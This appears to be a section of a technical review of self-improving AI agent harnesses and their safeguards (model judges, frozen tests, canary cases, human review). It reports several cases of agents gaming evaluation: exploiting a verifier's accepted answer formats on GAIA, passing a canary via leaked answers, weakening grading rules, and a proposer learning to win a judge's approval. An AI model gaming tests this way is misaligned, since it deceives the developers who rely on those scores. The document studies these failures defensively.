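The Teacher cannot overrule a rejection by the mechanical checks. It judges what those checks cannot, especially whether a proposed rule would still be correct if someone replaced every test case. For example, a 30-day refund limit taken from the shop's policy would pass, but the same limit guessed from three failed tickets should not, even if the wording is identical.

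### Thirteen rejections in about fifty iterations

Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversions in about 50 iterations across the ten suites:

| Event | Count |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after an edit, so the loop undid it | 6 |
| An edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| An edit added too many examples | 2 |
| An edit replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder | 1 |
| An agent passed a canary case | 1 |

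Wahi overstates the result by describing each event as a bad promotion that did not happen. An early prototype did promote the placeholder edit, and only a human audit caught it. The two edits with too many examples arose because the proposer's instructions allowed three examples and did not include the check's limit of one.

The six reversions are the best evidence about the Teacher, because it had approved all six edits. One edit cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. This matches a drop from eight passes to three in the smallest suite, which had nine cases and a clean baseline of 88.9%. Some of the other drops may have been noise, since any drop triggers a reversion and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one case. Wahi does not report how many edits the Teacher approved in total, so its error rate is unknown.

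In one run with 100 cases, the critic, proposer and Teacher together used about 15,000 tokens, while the evaluation used about 45 million. None of the safeguards intervened in that run. At those rates, a Teacher would save more tokens than it uses if it prevented even one wasted evaluation in 3,000, although it could also reject good edits. The mechanical checks use almost no compute, so it makes sense to run them first.

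The 13 events show that the checks sometimes fired, but there was no matching run without the safeguards to show how much worse the agents would have become. Shah and Kathrotia's comparison of gated edits with an unrestricted rewrite is closer to a controlled test, but it changed several things at once, and the clear benefit of the gated edits was lower token use, not more solved tasks.

### What the Teacher learns to accept, and what the proposer learns

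The Teacher reads text written to win its approval, and it has the usual weaknesses of a model judge. Retries make this worse. Suppose it wrongly approves 20% of bad drafts. If its verdicts were independent, a proposer with three attempts would get a bad edit approved 49% of the time:

$$
1-0.8^3\approx 0.49 .
$$

The actual risk could be higher, because Wahi's proposer retains the Teacher's objections while it revises. A draft that passes on the third attempt may be a better edit, or it may only be better at meeting this Teacher's objections. Capping the number of retries limits this problem but does not eliminate it.

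Rerunning the agent catches many edits that sound good but don't help, but how well this works depends on the evaluator's accuracy. In the two contract suites scored entirely by a judge, an edit that both the Teacher and the judge favored could pass every check without improving the agent's work.

Wahi has proposed a stricter scoring judge for code but has not tested it. One model would list the facts, a second would argue for a high score, a third would argue for a low one, and a fourth would decide. A confirmed critical memory leak would automatically cap the robustness score at 2 out of 5, so a persuasive argument could not raise it above that.

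### Frozen tests and canary cases

A frozen test set addresses overfitting. Wahi splits each suite into training and test sets once, before any editing begins, with a similar share of passing and failing cases in each. The models never see the test cases. After each round, the Orchestrator records only the overall test score and raises a warning if the training score has risen but the test score has not. Wahi does not use the test score to decide whether to keep an edit, so the score avoids some of the selection bias in Self-Harness's held-out scores.

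Most of the suites were too small for a held-out test, and Wahi did not set aside a test set for the seven with fewer than 20 cases. In the largest suite, one optimisation pass raised the training score by 11.1 points and the test score by 10.5. Wahi regards this as the only result that supports a claim of generalisation, but the test set had 19 cases, so the gain amounted to two more cases passed. The other test sets had four to eight cases, enough to reveal a collapse in performance but not a modest loss.

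A *canary case* is a test case whose expected answer is one that an agent doing the task properly would not produce. It helps detect cheating that a frozen test can miss, such as reading saved answers. The refund shop could add a ticket for a $40 kettle and list the correct refund as $41.37, even though nothing in the order or the policy explains that figure. An agent that refunds exactly $41.37 almost certainly got the figure from a leaked answer. The developers would look for the leak before trusting any other result from that run.

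The idea came by accident from a faulty contract case that treated a full stop as a violation. One canary takes little effort to write and can reveal a leak that nobody anticipated, but it will not reveal stock phrases, overfitting or a broken tool. An agent could also read the answers and deliberately fail the canary, although Wahi has not seen this happen.

Developers should also keep canaries out of the failures that the critic reads. Otherwise, the loop may treat the canary as a fault to repair and teach the agent to add $1.37 to kettle refunds.

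### A critic followed by a fixed gate

*HarnessX* combines a model's review with fixed checks. One model condenses the traces, plans what to change, writes candidate edits and then criticises them. Each candidate comes with a manifest that lists the changed files, the tasks the edit should fix and the tasks it might break. The model can request one revision before it ranks the candidates or rejects them all. Fixed code then checks that the manifest is complete, that new code runs, and that the agent can still solve every task it solved before.

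The developers tested the four roles by replacing them with a single agent. On 103 questions from GAIA, the staged version scored 87.4% and the single agent 86.4%, a difference of one question, so separating the roles did not measurably improve accuracy. It did reduce token use by 12%, probably because the later stages read short summaries instead of raw traces. The experiment did not test whether the critic reduced cheating, and the developers never ran the system without its gate.

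In *HarnessX*, two edits passed both the critic and the gate but later caused problems. One came from a GAIA run in which the agent's browser tool kept returning empty Wikipedia pages. The edit added a tool that fetched the text directly, and accuracy rose from 74.8% to 79.6%. The system's analysis of the next round's traces showed that most of the newly solved questions were real successes, but the agent had passed some by exploiting patterns in the answer format the verifier accepted. A later edit restricted the tool to questions where a second source could confirm the answer.

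The other edit came from a set of telecom customer-service tasks. In five consecutive rounds, the system added reminders to the agent's instructions. Compliance with the rules rose from 89.5% to 100%, then fell to 94.7% as the reminders began to conflict. The critic flagged all five edits as the same kind but approved a sixth, and compliance fell to 80.7%. Compliance recovered to 99.1% two rounds later, after a structural change replaced the reminders.

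The gate missed the growing conflict partly because it allows the agent two attempts at each task and counts one success as a pass. Suppose an edit cuts the chance of success on each attempt from 90% to 60%. The chance of at least one success falls only from 99% to 84%, so the task will usually still pass. Several such losses can accumulate before a task fails the gate. In another GAIA run, accuracy peaked at 73.8% in round four and ended at 49.5%, with the gate in place throughout.

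Keeping several versions of the harness prevented that collapse. The system sent each question to the version that had done best on similar ones, and tested each edit to a version only on the questions that version handled. Accuracy ended at its peak of 87.4%. This probably overstates how well the method would do on new questions, because the system used the same 103 questions to edit the harnesses, choose between them and measure the result.

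### What people review

The fixed gate in *HarnessX* can require human approval for risky edits, but its experiments did not use that option. Companies' own accounts are more informative about human review in practice, though none includes a separate measurement of its effect.

In its notebook on the financial analyst, OpenAI suggests starting with a setup where the system proposes a set of changes and a developer approves them before they take effect. Developers can add approval steps for traces, tests and deployment, or automate the whole loop once they trust the tests. OpenAI also advises checking that the model-written tests measure the right behaviour.

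That check needs to include which agent's answers the tests score. The notebook's five tests score stored answers from the original agent, so a developer has to connect them to the edited agent before using them as a gate. Otherwise, all the tests are likely to pass again, whatever the edit did.

*Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prepared 7,000 tax returns for accounting firms. Accountants correct the drafts, and the system groups repeated differences between its drafts and the filed returns. A person then has to separate real errors from differences that reflect an accountant's preference or information added later. Codex receives the confirmed errors, writes a fix and runs the tests, and engineers decide whether to release the fix. Unclear cases go back to the product team.

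The share of returns with at least 75% of their fields correct rose from about a quarter at launch to 86% within six weeks. Engineers were also working on the product, so the improvement did not come from the loop alone. The measure treats the filed return as correct, so an error that the accountant misses counts as a success.

Codex can read the production records in this system but cannot change them. The tests and grading rules are less protected because they sit in the folder that Codex edits. It may adjust a grading rule that counts normal differences as errors. Such a change can be legitimate, but an engineer who reviews only the agent's code could miss one that makes the test easier.

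LangChain uses both held-out tests and human review. *Better Harness* (Trivedy, 2026) divides the tests for each type of behaviour into an optimisation set and a held-out set, and limits each experiment to one targeted change. Human reviewers then look for problems that the scores miss, and often find instructions that fit the optimisation tasks too closely. These instructions waste tokens on every run, but they would accumulate if LangChain relied on tests alone, because they do not lower the held-out scores.

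The developers of goose, an open-source coding agent, give people a larger role. *Self-improving agents still need humans* (2026) treats leaderboard rank as a noisy measure and uses benchmark failures as bug reports. The team usually tests with Claude Sonnet instead of the strongest available model, so there are enough failures to study. Goose compares a failed run with another harness's successful run on the same task and explains the difference. After a person reviews several of these explanations and decides on the general lesson, goose writes the fix.

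In one comparison, goose analysed an image with code, while the successful agent looked at it directly. The team had accidentally deleted goose's tool for opening images from disk. In other runs, goose kept exploring after it had enough information and ran out of turns, so the team began telling it how many turns it had used. Restoring the tool and reporting the turn count should both help outside the benchmark. Human judgement is especially useful here because the comparison includes the task's reference solution, and an automatic proposer could easily write hints from that solution into the harness.

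Some faults will still reach users. AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* recommends testing changes offline and releasing them gradually, because a bad automatic update could otherwise affect every running agent at once. The refund shop might try a new harness on 5% of its tickets first. A fault would then affect fewer customers, but someone would still have to notice it.

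Execution logs are too long for a person to read in full. One round of GAIA tests in *HarnessX* produces about 10 million tokens of logs, or roughly 7.5 million words, which would take 500 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The system condenses them to about 10,000 tokens, but a reviewer who reads only the summary is relying on a model to have kept the important details.

Reading the traces of tasks whose results changed is more practical. The edit that exploited the verifier's answer format raised the score by only five questions, so a reviewer could have checked every newly solved one. This would miss a shortcut on tasks the agent already passed, so the reviewer should also read a random sample. If a shortcut appears in 2% of runs, a random sample of 50 traces has a 64% chance of including at least one example, though the reviewer would still have to recognise it.
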